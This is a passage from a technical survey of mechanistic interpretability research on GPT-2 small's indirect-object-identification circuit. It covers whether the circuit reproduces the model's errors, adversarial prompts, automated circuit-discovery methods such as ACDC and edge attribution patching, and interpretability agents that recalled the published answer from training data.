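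They tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of these errors and the extended one 75.1%. On the prompts the model got right, agreement with the model fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit therefore matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct choices, a net gain of 31 prompts. It also has more than three times as many head-position nodes, so it is more useful for diagnosing what the original lacks than for replacing it.

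Two controls suggest that the extension does more than make the circuit error-prone. Random extensions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. The original circuit reproduced only 20% when given a constant bias toward the subject's name, large enough to cause the same loss on correct prompts. The extension also helped under resample ablation, raising error reproduction from 41% to 61% and improving agreement on correct prompts. On a further 5,200 prompts, however, it lost 0.85 points on correct prompts, more than the half point the researchers had meant to allow.

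They then traced how the extended circuit arrives at the 137 additional errors, and found two influences that the original circuit leaves out.

The first comes from the object word. For example, given the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". Some of the added heads carry information from the object word, which changes what the S-inhibition heads read from the second mention of the subject. The S-inhibition heads' signal then changes the name movers' queries, so the name movers attend more to "Courtney". When the researchers patched only this altered signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, the circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

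One experiment tested the role of the object itself by replacing what the added heads read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack", without changing where those heads attended. The circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the S-inhibition heads were also held at their earlier outputs, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, but some takes other routes. Because the experiment used only one substitute word, it cannot show which property of the object matters.

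Compared with the list of kisses and necklaces, this is more direct evidence that something about the object affects the choice of name. The original search was unlikely to find this effect because it used ABC prompts, which do not isolate it.

The second influence comes from early processing of the indirect object's name. Five heads in the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10) act at that name's position and, together with later MLPs, change the keys that the name movers use to find it. In one example, a name mover attends less to "Katie", the right answer, while a negative name mover attends to it more. Both changes favour "Vanessa". Patching only the keys at the indirect object into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching those at other positions reproduced none.

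Wang and colleagues had set these keys aside because the right name comes before the repetition. That reasoning is sound, but the keys can still differ between names and make some harder to retrieve. This would fit with errors clustering on names such as Katie, although nobody has tested whether it causes the errors with Lisa.

The two influences overlap, since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137. The extended circuit still misses about a quarter of the model's errors, and the tracing covers only the errors the circuit recovered. Zhang and colleagues present reproducing the model's errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation, because a circuit could make the same mistake for a different reason.

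### A circuit for each prompt

If the object and the particular names affect the outcome, a single circuit for the whole task may blend several computations. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying the signals that cause each head to attend where it does. The circuits for GPT-2 small averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges. They fell into two clear groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, with no obvious grouping by wording. Wording mattered more in the similarly sized Pythia-160M.

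In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 receives different signals in the two groups of prompts. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", which makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". In ABBA prompts, the right name comes first, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about sentence structure. The descriptions of these signals are suggestive rather than conclusive because a language model wrote them.

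It is debatable whether these are two mechanisms or one. The signals that reach head 9.9 in the two groups have a negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. But Merullo and colleagues already found that a single direction can steer this head toward the first name or the second, depending on its sign, so one mechanism with a two-valued position signal would also produce opposite signals. The mark on "Kelly" would be a more substantial difference, since it suggests that the correct name's keys contain useful information about position.

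In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used a different method and also found that circuits for single IOI prompts vary with the template in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

How much circuits vary from prompt to prompt depends on the size of the components they are made of. In the newer models they studied, Li and Subramani also found circuits for individual examples of each task. When they used EAP-IG to find circuits of heads and MLPs, a median of 88.6% of the components in each example's circuit appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. For circuits of individual neurons, the median was 3.9%. The same heads and MLPs can therefore recur across prompts even if the details of what they compute differ.

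A good average score cannot rule out such a mixture. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) combined prompts from two unrelated tasks, arithmetic and recalling which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit found from the combined prompts recovered 92% of performance on arithmetic and 70% on the box task. The circuit found from arithmetic alone scored −17% on the box task, so the combined circuit had evidently merged two mechanisms. They also compared circuits for different versions of IOI in GPT-2 small, such as prompts with three people or with letters for names. In all seven pairs of versions, at least one circuit did not work well on the other version's prompts.

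Differences between the circuits for two prompts can also come from the search method. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for circuits of 1,000 edges, about 3% of the edges in GPT-2 small. Circuits found from single IOI prompts recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on those prompts, while a circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's overall performance. For some prompts, a circuit found from another IOI prompt worked better than the prompt's own. Wu and Barez attribute this to noise in the gradients used to score edges and to interactions between edges that the scores don't capture.

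They address this by finding one circuit from the prompt and one from each of nine others, then keeping whichever scores best on the original prompt. This greatly improves the scores, but choosing a circuit by the same measure later used to evaluate it is bound to help. For one prompt, they compared these ten circuits, each with 500 edges, with one found from the whole dataset. Only 66 edges appeared in all of them. These edges may form a common core, but because the scores are so noisy, differences in the other edges are poor evidence that the model treats the prompts differently.

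Circuits for single prompts could be well suited to studying the model's mistakes, but researchers have mostly used them to study its correct answers. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* covers only IOI prompts that the models answered correctly. Chen and colleagues also removed the model's errors from their IOI data before searching for alternative circuits, so their results cannot show whether any of those circuits reproduce the errors.

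## Whether the model follows the three-step algorithm

Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 heads mainly produce GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. They also claimed that these heads together carry out a three-step algorithm: list the names, remove the repeated ones and output the one that remains. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, because the heads might follow some other rule that gives the same answers on ordinary IOI prompts. Even reproducing every one of the model's errors would not establish which rule the circuit's heads follow.

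### From the heads to the algorithm

Wang and colleagues introduce the algorithm as one that "suffices" for the task, and then say that the circuit implements it. Getting from the heads to the algorithm takes four premises:

1. The heads in the circuit produce the behaviour.
2. Each class of heads does the job that its step requires.
3. The heads pass on the information that the algorithm needs, namely which names have occurred more than once.
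4. The heads treat every repeated name in this way, and not only the subject's name at S2.

The evidence for the first premise is good, though incomplete. The second is also well supported for individual classes of heads, but the classes match the steps only loosely. Wang and colleagues assign the duplicate-token heads to the first step, the S-inhibition heads to the second and the name movers to the third. But the first step is to list the names, and duplicate-token heads match repeated tokens of any kind, including random ones. No class of heads makes a list. The nearest equivalent is the name movers' tendency to attend to names, which belongs to the last step.

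The third premise is weaker. The S-inhibition heads mostly signal position, which according to Kissane and colleagues is largely whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". This signal can rule out one of two names, but it does not record which names have repeated.

The model may be picking out the right name directly as well as ruling out the wrong one. In BABA prompts, the signals traced by *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* mark the indirect object as the second item in a pair, a description that does not mention repetition. One of the descriptions for ABBA prompts does mention it, referring to tokens that "repeat or mirror a preceding element". A head's attention shares add up to one, so selecting Mary and eliminating John have much the same effect when there are only two candidates. The wording of these descriptions is weak evidence,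 however, because only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted the text where the signal was strong significantly better than it fitted random text.

The benchmark *MIB* tests methods on the S-inhibition heads using a weighted sum of the token and position signals as its hypothesis, instead of the three steps. It scores methods by the squared error between the logits this sum predicts and the model's own. The weighted sum suits the measurements better than a rule that removes a name, because it predicts how strongly the model prefers one name to the other. But the benchmark leaves out prompts that the model gets wrong, so it would not show whether a rule fails on them.

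Ordinary IOI prompts cannot test the fourth premise, because the repeated name is always both the subject of the last clause and the most frequent name. The table shows three rules that give the same answer on these prompts, and what each predicts when the sentence mentions someone again before "John gave a drink to".

| Rule | Ordinary prompt | Extra mention of John | One extra mention of Mary | Two extra mentions of Mary |
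|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard every repeated name | Mary | Mary | No answer | No answer |
| Discard the subject of the last clause | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Discard the name that occurs most often | Mary | Mary | No answer | John |

The first rule is the three-step algorithm, and the second is how Wang and colleagues describe the task in the same paper. The two rules give different answers when Mary's name repeats.

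### Why a close match is not enough

Researchers can also compare an algorithm with a model by intervening on both. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for the repeated name. On the example sentence, its value is "John" and the algorithm outputs "Mary". The researcher replaces this value with "Mary", the repeated name in a second sentence, and the algorithm outputs "John". The researcher then finds the activations that supposedly hold this variable in the model, replaces them with their values from the second sentence, and checks whether the model's answer changes in the same way. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such trials in which the two outputs agree.

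A perfect score is not enough to show which algorithm a model follows. Méloux and colleagues tested two different algorithms for XOR on one of their small networks, and each matched the network perfectly in several different places.

The method can fail more badly than this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if the mapping between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complicated. They then applied flexible mappings to language models with random weights and reached 100% accuracy on the IOI task. Those models could not do the task, so the accuracy must have come from the mapping.

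Requiring a linear mapping avoids this problem, though it assumes that the model stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler mappings were enough as training progressed, so a match through a simple mapping is still some evidence that the model follows the algorithm. This objection doesn't apply to the original IOI experiments, because Wang and colleagues swapped the outputs of whole heads and learned no mapping. The limitation of those experiments is that they used ordinary prompts, on which the model matches the other two rules in the table as closely as it matches the algorithm.

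### The original adversarial examples

Wang and colleagues tested prompts on which the rules give different answers. They reasoned that a model that relies on detecting repetition should perform poorly when both names repeat, so they added a short, unrelated sentence naming the indirect object. In one prompt, "Mary had a good day" comes after John and Mary go to the store and before John gives away a bottle of milk. As a control, they added the same sentences about the subject instead.

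| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the IO name | Subject preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

In the control, adding a sentence about the subject slightly raised the logit difference, so the extra length doesn't explain the model's worse performance. Repeating the indirect object's name causes it, as Wang and colleagues predicted.

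A model that followed the three steps would remove both names and have no basis for choosing between them, so it should prefer each about half the time, with an average logit difference near zero. GPT-2 small instead preferred the right name on more than three quarters of the prompts, and a logit difference of 1.23 corresponds to odds of about 3.4 to 1 in favour of that name. Repetition clearly affects the choice, but something else also favours the right name.

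Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens on these prompts. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second mention of the indirect object as well as to S2. Neither ordinary IOI prompts nor ABC prompts contain a second mention of the indirect object, so analyzing those prompts could not have revealed this. They also concede that a person could have found such simple examples without knowing about the circuit, which makes the successful prediction weaker evidence of the explanation's value.

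### S2 hacking

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues ran both the model and the circuit on prompts of this kind. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object twice, for example by adding "Mary was happy" to the usual sentence just before John gives the drink, and their TripleIO prompts mention it three times.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a percentage of model |
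|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The model still favours the right name on average, with odds of about 8 to 1 on DoubleIO prompts and 3.4 to 1 on TripleIO prompts. The lower odds on TripleIO prompts suggest that the number of mentions matters. But the model does not simply discard the most frequent name, because it would then favour "John" on TripleIO prompts. The wording around the extra mention probably matters too, since DoubleIO prompts repeat the same name as the original adversarial examples, yet the logit difference is 2.118 instead of 1.23.

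The circuit's results are stranger. Its logit difference stays fairly close to the 3.10 that it had on ordinary prompts in the original tests, as if the extra mentions of Mary were not there. Nainani and colleagues call the cause "S2 hacking", and it comes from the way researchers run a circuit by itself:

1. In the full model, every head runs at every position. The duplicate-token and induction heads can therefore detect a repetition at the second "Mary" and another at the second "John".
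2. The S-inhibition heads read from both places. One signal tells the name movers to avoid "John" and the other tells them to avoid "Mary", so the two work against each other.
3. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at S2, the second "John". Everywhere else, the researchers replace these heads' outputs with averages over reference prompts.
4. This replacement erases the signal that "Mary" has repeated. The second "John" is now the only repetition that the rest of the circuit can use.
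5. The S-inhibition heads pass on an unopposed signal to avoid "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" more strongly than they do in the full model.

The difficult part of a DoubleIO prompt is deciding which of the two repeated names to avoid. The researchers make that decision for the circuit in the third step, because they must know which token is the second mention of the subject before they can choose where to keep the heads running. The high scores therefore result from the ablation and are not evidence that the 26 heads can solve the harder problem by themselves. The same choice is harmless on ordinary prompts, where S2 is the only place a name repeats.

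Nainani and colleagues also looked for circuits that fit the new prompts. The circuits they found keep all 26 heads and add only edges that bring further input to them, 10 in one case and 20 in the other. This is much better evidence than the inflated scores that the model reuses the same heads. It is weaker evidence that the model follows the same procedure, because an extra input can change what the same head responds to.

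In this work, previous-token head 2.2 favours the first-mentioned name when both names repeat, which could make that name easier for an induction head to match than the other. This preference cannot be how the model distinguishes the giver from the recipient in general, because the first name belongs to the recipient in ABBA order and to the giver in BABA order. A fixed preference for the first name would therefore help in one order and hurt in the other.

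### A repeated name inside a place name

An added sentence such as "Mary had a good day" both repeats a name and makes Mary the subject of a clause. In August 2026, a forum author tried to separate these two effects by putting the repeated name inside a place name. In the test version of one prompt, John and Mary go to "Mary Park" before John gives a drink to someone, and in the control version they go to "Cedar Park". Combining 8 templates with 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of prompts.

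The logit difference fell by an average of only 0.23. The model gave the right name the higher logit on 94.5% of the test prompts, compared with 95.4% of the controls, a change of about one prompt in 128. The average drop was statistically significant (p = 0.0024), but the size of the drop varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 0.84). The pairs share templates and names, so they are not fully independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the p-value implies.

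The duplicate-token heads detected the repetition, so a failure to detect it does not explain the small effect. From the "Mary" in "Mary Park", they gave 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention to the earlier "Mary", about as much as for the subject. In the control prompts, the figure was almost zero. The S-inhibition heads mostly continued to attend to the second "John". One did not change, and two others shifted noticeably toward the extra "Mary" but still attended more to "John" on average. The name movers still attended mainly to the indirect object.

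On these prompts, detecting that a name has repeated is not enough to suppress it, which is direct evidence against the fourth premise. The author drew a similarly narrow conclusion and asked for corrections in case the test was based on a misreading of the original hypothesis. The author had not patched any heads or decoded their outputs, and so could not say what drives the S-inhibition heads on these prompts.

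The lack of patching matters because an extra "Mary" can have two opposite effects. It may lead the S-inhibition heads to suppress that name, but it also gives the name movers another place to copy it from. A net change of 0.23 could be the sum of two larger changes that nearly cancel out. The result is also harder to interpret because the negative name movers shifted toward the extra "Mary" much more than the name movers did, and the author had no explanation for this.

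### Does the circuit generalize, or was the algorithm wrong?

Nainani and colleagues take their results to mean that the circuit is more flexible than researchers had recognised, because the same heads handle prompts on which the algorithm gives no answer. The same results can equally count against the algorithm, because it does not describe what the model does if the model regularly gets the right answer on prompts where the algorithm gives none.

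These readings conflict only if "circuit" means both the heads and the procedure. The set of heads does seem to generalize, but the three-step algorithm fails as a description of the rule they follow on the first prompts that distinguish it from the alternatives. For the circuit both to generalize and to implement the algorithm, the heads would have to switch to some other procedure whenever both names repeat, and none of these experiments shows a switch.

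A single mechanism could account for both kinds of prompt. Suppose each repeated name produces a signal to avoid that name, with a strength that depends on how much the S-inhibition heads attend to the repetition. When one name is repeated, this gives the same answers as the algorithm. When two are repeated, the signals oppose each other. If the second "John" supplied 70% of the total signal and the second "Mary" 30%, the net signal would be 40% of its usual strength. The formula for the token and position signals would then give a logit difference of 1.32 instead of 3.30, close to the 1.23 in the original adversarial examples. The 70% is invented, but the calculation shows that a partial loss of confidence doesn't require a second procedure.

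This account also fits the small effect of "Mary Park", where the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to "John". But it does not answer the main question, which is why those heads prefer the second "John". Wang and colleagues could not explain this attention pattern even on ordinary prompts, where it has little effect on which name the model predicts, but it may determine the prediction when both names repeat.

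The heads could be responding to the subject of the last clause or to the most recent name. The second "John" is both the subject and the most recent name in the adversarial examples, the DoubleIO example and the "Mary Park" prompts. A sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store. John, sitting beside Mary, gave a drink to" would distinguish between these explanations, because John is the subject but Mary is the most recent name.

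## Automated circuit discovery tested on this task

Researchers can use the list of 26 heads to test algorithms that search for circuits, even if they doubt the rule that Wang and colleagues proposed for the heads. Finding the heads by hand took many patching experiments and judgement about what to patch next, which is hard to repeat for large models or for many behaviours. An algorithm that automates the search has to be tested on circuits that are already known, and in 2023 there were few. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used five. The IOI circuit was the largest, with 1,041 edges in the paper's version, compared with 262 for the next largest.

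### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues divide circuit research into three steps: choosing a behaviour and a way to measure it; choosing the units of the explanation, such as heads or neurons; and patching repeatedly to remove whatever does not matter. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates only the third step. A person still has to work out what the remaining components do.

ACDC works backward from the output:

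1. Start with every edge in the model.
2. Take one edge that enters the current node, and replace what travels along it with its value from a contrast prompt.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining circuit. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

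A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Since removals are permanent, the order of testing can matter. If either of two edges is enough for the task, ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other is still there, and keeps the one it tests second, because the task now depends on it.

For IOI, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template, with ABC prompts as the contrast. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all of which belong to the manual circuit. The run took eight minutes on one GPU because they did not separate each head's queries, keys and values. Some of the larger runs took several hours. One passage in the paper includes previous-token heads among the nine, but another lists them as missing.

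The negative name movers were not among the nine. At a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and included them, but it also included heads outside the manual circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference instead, it did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. This is expected, because removing a head that works against the right name improves the score.

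### Scoring a search against the manual circuit

Conmy and colleagues compared algorithms by how well they classified each edge as inside or outside the published circuit. The true-positive rate is the share of the published edges that an algorithm finds. The false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it wrongly includes. Each threshold gives one circuit and so one pair of rates, and plotting the pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect search and about 0.5 for guessing.

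The table shows the areas for ACDC and two older methods that Conmy and colleagues adapted. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep, and head importance scoring ranks components by their gradients. Both methods select components, so the researchers counted every edge between two selected components as part of the circuit.

| Replacement values | Quantity optimised | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
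|---|---|---|---|---|
| From ABC prompts | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| From ABC prompts | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Zeros | KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Zeros | Logit difference | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC has the highest score in the first row but the lowest in the second, so the ranking depends on settings that a user could reasonably choose either way. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence, partly because an algorithm that maximises the logit difference can overshoot. Some of the small circuits they found by maximising it had logit differences above 15, several times the model's own.

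An algorithm can have a high area under the ROC curve and still return many wrong edges, because the published circuit contains only about 3% of the model's edges. For example, an algorithm that finds 80% of the published edges with a false-positive rate of 3% would return about 830 correct edges and more than 950 incorrect ones.

### Edge attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, and GPT-2 small has more than 32,000. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effects of all the edges at once. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), runs the model forward on the original prompt and on the contrast prompt, then computes gradients on the original prompt. The score of an edge from component *u* to component *v* is

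score = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · ∇ᵥ*L*

Here *z*ᵤ and *z*′ᵤ are the outputs of *u* on the original and contrast prompts, and ∇ᵥ*L* is the gradient of the metric *L* with respect to the input of *v*. The score estimates how much patching that edge alone would change the metric. The user ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps as many of the top edges as desired.

Suppose the output of S-inhibition head 8.6 has only two dimensions, and we want to score the edge from it to the queries of name mover 9.9. The output is (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0.5, 1) on the contrast prompt, so the change is (−1.5, 0). If the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input to those queries is (0.4, −0.3), the score is −1.5 × 0.4 + 0 × (−0.3) = −0.6, which means that patching the edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.6. The same gradient can be used for every other edge into 9.9's queries,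 because their input is the sum of everything that arrives there.

EAP had a larger area under the ROC curve than ACDC, averaged over IOI and two other tasks. On IOI, only six edges outside the published circuit had EAP scores beyond ±0.25. These results are surprising because EAP only roughly approximates the kind of patching that ACDC does exactly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the measured effects of patching and found an R² of 0.27. EAP typically overestimated the effects by a factor of about two.

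The scores are also biased towards the end of the circuit. Edges leaving the name movers mostly had negative scores and edges leaving the negative name movers mostly had positive ones, as their roles suggest. But the scores for edges leaving the S-inhibition, induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads centred on zero. A method that keeps only the highest-scoring edges can therefore find the heads that write the answer but miss many of the heads that determine which name to write.

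### Integrated gradients

EAP can miss the effect of patching an edge because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and patching makes a large one. Suppose an edge carries a single number *z* directly from the input, and the metric equals *z* up to a maximum of 1. If *z* is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the metric is flat at *z* = 3, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

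Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by averaging the gradient over *m* blends of the two prompts:

score = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ᵥ*L*(blend *k*)

Blend *k* is an input whose embeddings lie *k*/*m* of the way from the contrast prompt to the original. With five steps, *z* in the example takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the rest, so it averages 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This still underestimates the true effect of −1, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant. Unlike ordinary EAP, this method, called EAP-IG, can also use KL divergence as its metric. Ordinary EAP takes the gradient with nothing patched, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is therefore zero for every edge.

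EAP-IG clearly improved on EAP for several tasks, but not for IOI. Hanna and colleagues scored circuits on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on contrast prompts and 1 is its normal performance. On IOI, the EAP and EAP-IG circuits both levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from measured patching effects on the logit difference quickly passed 0.8. The gradient approximation therefore led to lower-scoring circuits on this task, even with EAP-IG's averaging.

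### Edge Pruning

ACDC tests edges one at a time, and the two gradient methods score each edge as if all the others were intact. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead adjust all the edges together. Each edge from *j* to *i* gets a dial *m*ⱼᵢ between 0 and 1, and the input to component *i* becomes

Σⱼ [*m*ⱼᵢ *y*ⱼ + (1 − *m*ⱼᵢ) *ỹ*ⱼ]

where *y*ⱼ is the output of *j* in the current run and *ỹ*ⱼ is its output on the contrast prompt. At 1 the edge is fully present, at 0 it is fully patched, and at 0.7 it carries a mixture. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent changes the dials to keep the circuit's predictions close to the model's, under a constraint that pushes most dials toward 0. At the end, the method rounds every dial to 0 or 1.

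Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on a version of IOI with 30 templates. Unlike earlier studies, they evaluated the circuits on prompts they had not used in the search. The table compares circuits that leave out about 96.6% of the edges.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
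| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

If the model were certain of the right name, a circuit that gave each of the two names a probability of one half would have a KL divergence of 0.69. ACDC's divergence here was higher than that. The gap between the methods was much smaller on the single template that Conmy and colleagues had used, so ACDC's success in the original test seems to depend partly on how uniform the prompts were. Edge Pruning also found a circuit that matched ACDC's performance with less than half as many edges.

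A low average divergence can hide failures on individual inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that circuits from Edge Pruning miss most of the model's errors. Bhaskar and colleagues themselves warn that a circuit could match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent its computation.

### A hybrid that keeps the S-inhibition heads

EAP takes seconds, while Edge Pruning takes most of an hour. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) combined them in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They first ran EAP with a very low threshold, removing only the edges that looked least important. They then ran Edge Pruning on the remaining edges, using the EAP scores to set the initial mask values. The results below are for IOI circuits that leave out about 94% of the edges.

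| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 s |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 s |

Gu and colleagues say they calculated accuracy with the manual circuit as the reference. The hybrid takes 46% less time than Edge Pruning alone but is slightly worse on every other measure in the table.

When EAP alone had to produce a very small circuit, it lost some of the four S-inhibition heads, while the hybrid kept them all. EAP's losses fit the near-zero scores that Syed and colleagues had reported for edges from these heads. The heads perform the same function and affect the answer mainly by redirecting the name movers' attention, so each connection can look unimportant by itself. A loose first filter keeps these connections until Edge Pruning can adjust them together. But Gu and colleagues do not show that Edge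 Pruning alone would lose these heads, so the hybrid's demonstrated advantage over it is speed. They tested only IOI in GPT-2 small.

### IOI in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides shared tasks and scores for comparing circuit discovery methods. Its IOI dataset is much more varied than the original, with 43 templates, 166 first names, 247 places and 319 objects. The benchmark uses the task with four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Every name must be a single token in all four.

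For these models, the benchmark measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes, with ABC prompts as the contrast, rather than checking circuits against the published list of heads, which would be of no use for the three newer models. It combines the results into two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness, so the best score is zero. Having both scores is useful, for example, when a circuit leaves out the negative name movers. This raises the circuit's logit difference, which improves the first score but can worsen the second if the circuit then outperforms the model.

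*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a circuit-finding competition based on the benchmark did particularly well by combining several existing methods and by filtering out components whose measured contributions were unstable. This suggests that noise in the scores had been a large part of the problem. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) adjusts the gradients themselves to account for interactions between components, and tests this correction on the benchmark, including IOI.

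### Whether the manual circuit is ground truth

ROC scores against the manual circuit are meaningful only if the circuit's individual edges are correct. Wang and colleagues did not publish the list of 1,041 edges. Conmy and colleagues built it from the original diagram by connecting every head in one class to every head in the next, wherever the diagram had an arrow between the classes. They also added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, which the original work had left unexplained. On their prompts, the resulting circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the model. They acknowledge that it probably includes unnecessary edges and omits some important ones.

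Tests on compiled models show how much an answer key can distort the results. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two of them, the one described earlier that calculates the proportion of "x" tokens and another that reverses a list. ACDC's areas under the curve were only 0.679 and 0.200 when the replacement values came from other inputs, but both were 1 when the replacement values were zeros.

Miller and colleagues traced the poor scores to the key, which listed the edges that are necessary under zero ablation. In the first model, these include the edge that carries token positions. A search that inserts values from another input can correctly leave that edge out, but the key counted this as a mistake. ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring all recovered both circuits perfectly when they were scored against the edges that are necessary under their own ablation. Miller and colleagues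 had also changed the last two methods to select edges instead of whole components, so the new key may not account for all of the improvement.

The manual IOI circuit has a similar mismatch when used as an answer key. ACDC removes single edges at all token positions, using values from individual prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues mean-ablated whole heads at particular positions. The manual circuit's score changes with these choices, so the best circuit for an algorithm to find probably changes too. Nobody can correct this key as Miller and colleagues corrected the one for the compiled models, because GPT-2 small has no source program.

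A circuit can also match the manual circuit closely and still fail completely at the task. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the manual IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. A circuit with nearly all the right heads can still lack a connection they depend on. On a different task, the researchers attributed a similar failure to a missing edge from the input to the first MLP.

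They do see one possible use for overlap, as a rough check on completeness. A circuit without the negative name movers can be highly faithful on average, and comparing it with the manual circuit would reveal what is missing. This check requires only that the listed heads matter, and their importance is much better established than that of the 1,041 edges.

### Agents that already know the answer

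ACDC and its successors find components but do not explain them. Researchers have begun using language models to write the explanations, and the published IOI explanation also serves as a reference for grading these. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received 20 prompts and a list of heads from the circuit. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts before describing what each head does. A second model, GPT-5, matched these descriptions to the published ones. The study covered six circuits, two of them for IOI. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude was given a fixed set of results and answered once.

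The researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results. It recited the classes, their functions and the individual heads. It got the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous-token heads right, and it listed the three real duplicate-token heads but wrongly added 1.4 and 2.2 (a previous-token head). GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

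This knowledge was hard to see in the agent's ordinary work. Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, although one from the simpler system called head 9.9 a "name mover". To test whether the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the experimental results. Accuracy changed little until the scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. The systems were therefore using the evidence to some extent, since scrambling would not have affected answers recited purely from memory. But memory may still have helped them interpret weak evidence, which would also explain why they tolerated so much noise.

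Because the answer is now in the training data, a language model's correct account of the IOI heads is poor evidence that it could explain a circuit nobody has described. A wrong account is still informative, perhaps more so, because the model failed despite having been trained on the answer. Search algorithms such as ACDC avoid this problem because they can't reproduce a published answer from training data, but their developers also know the answer and could tune the settings toward it.

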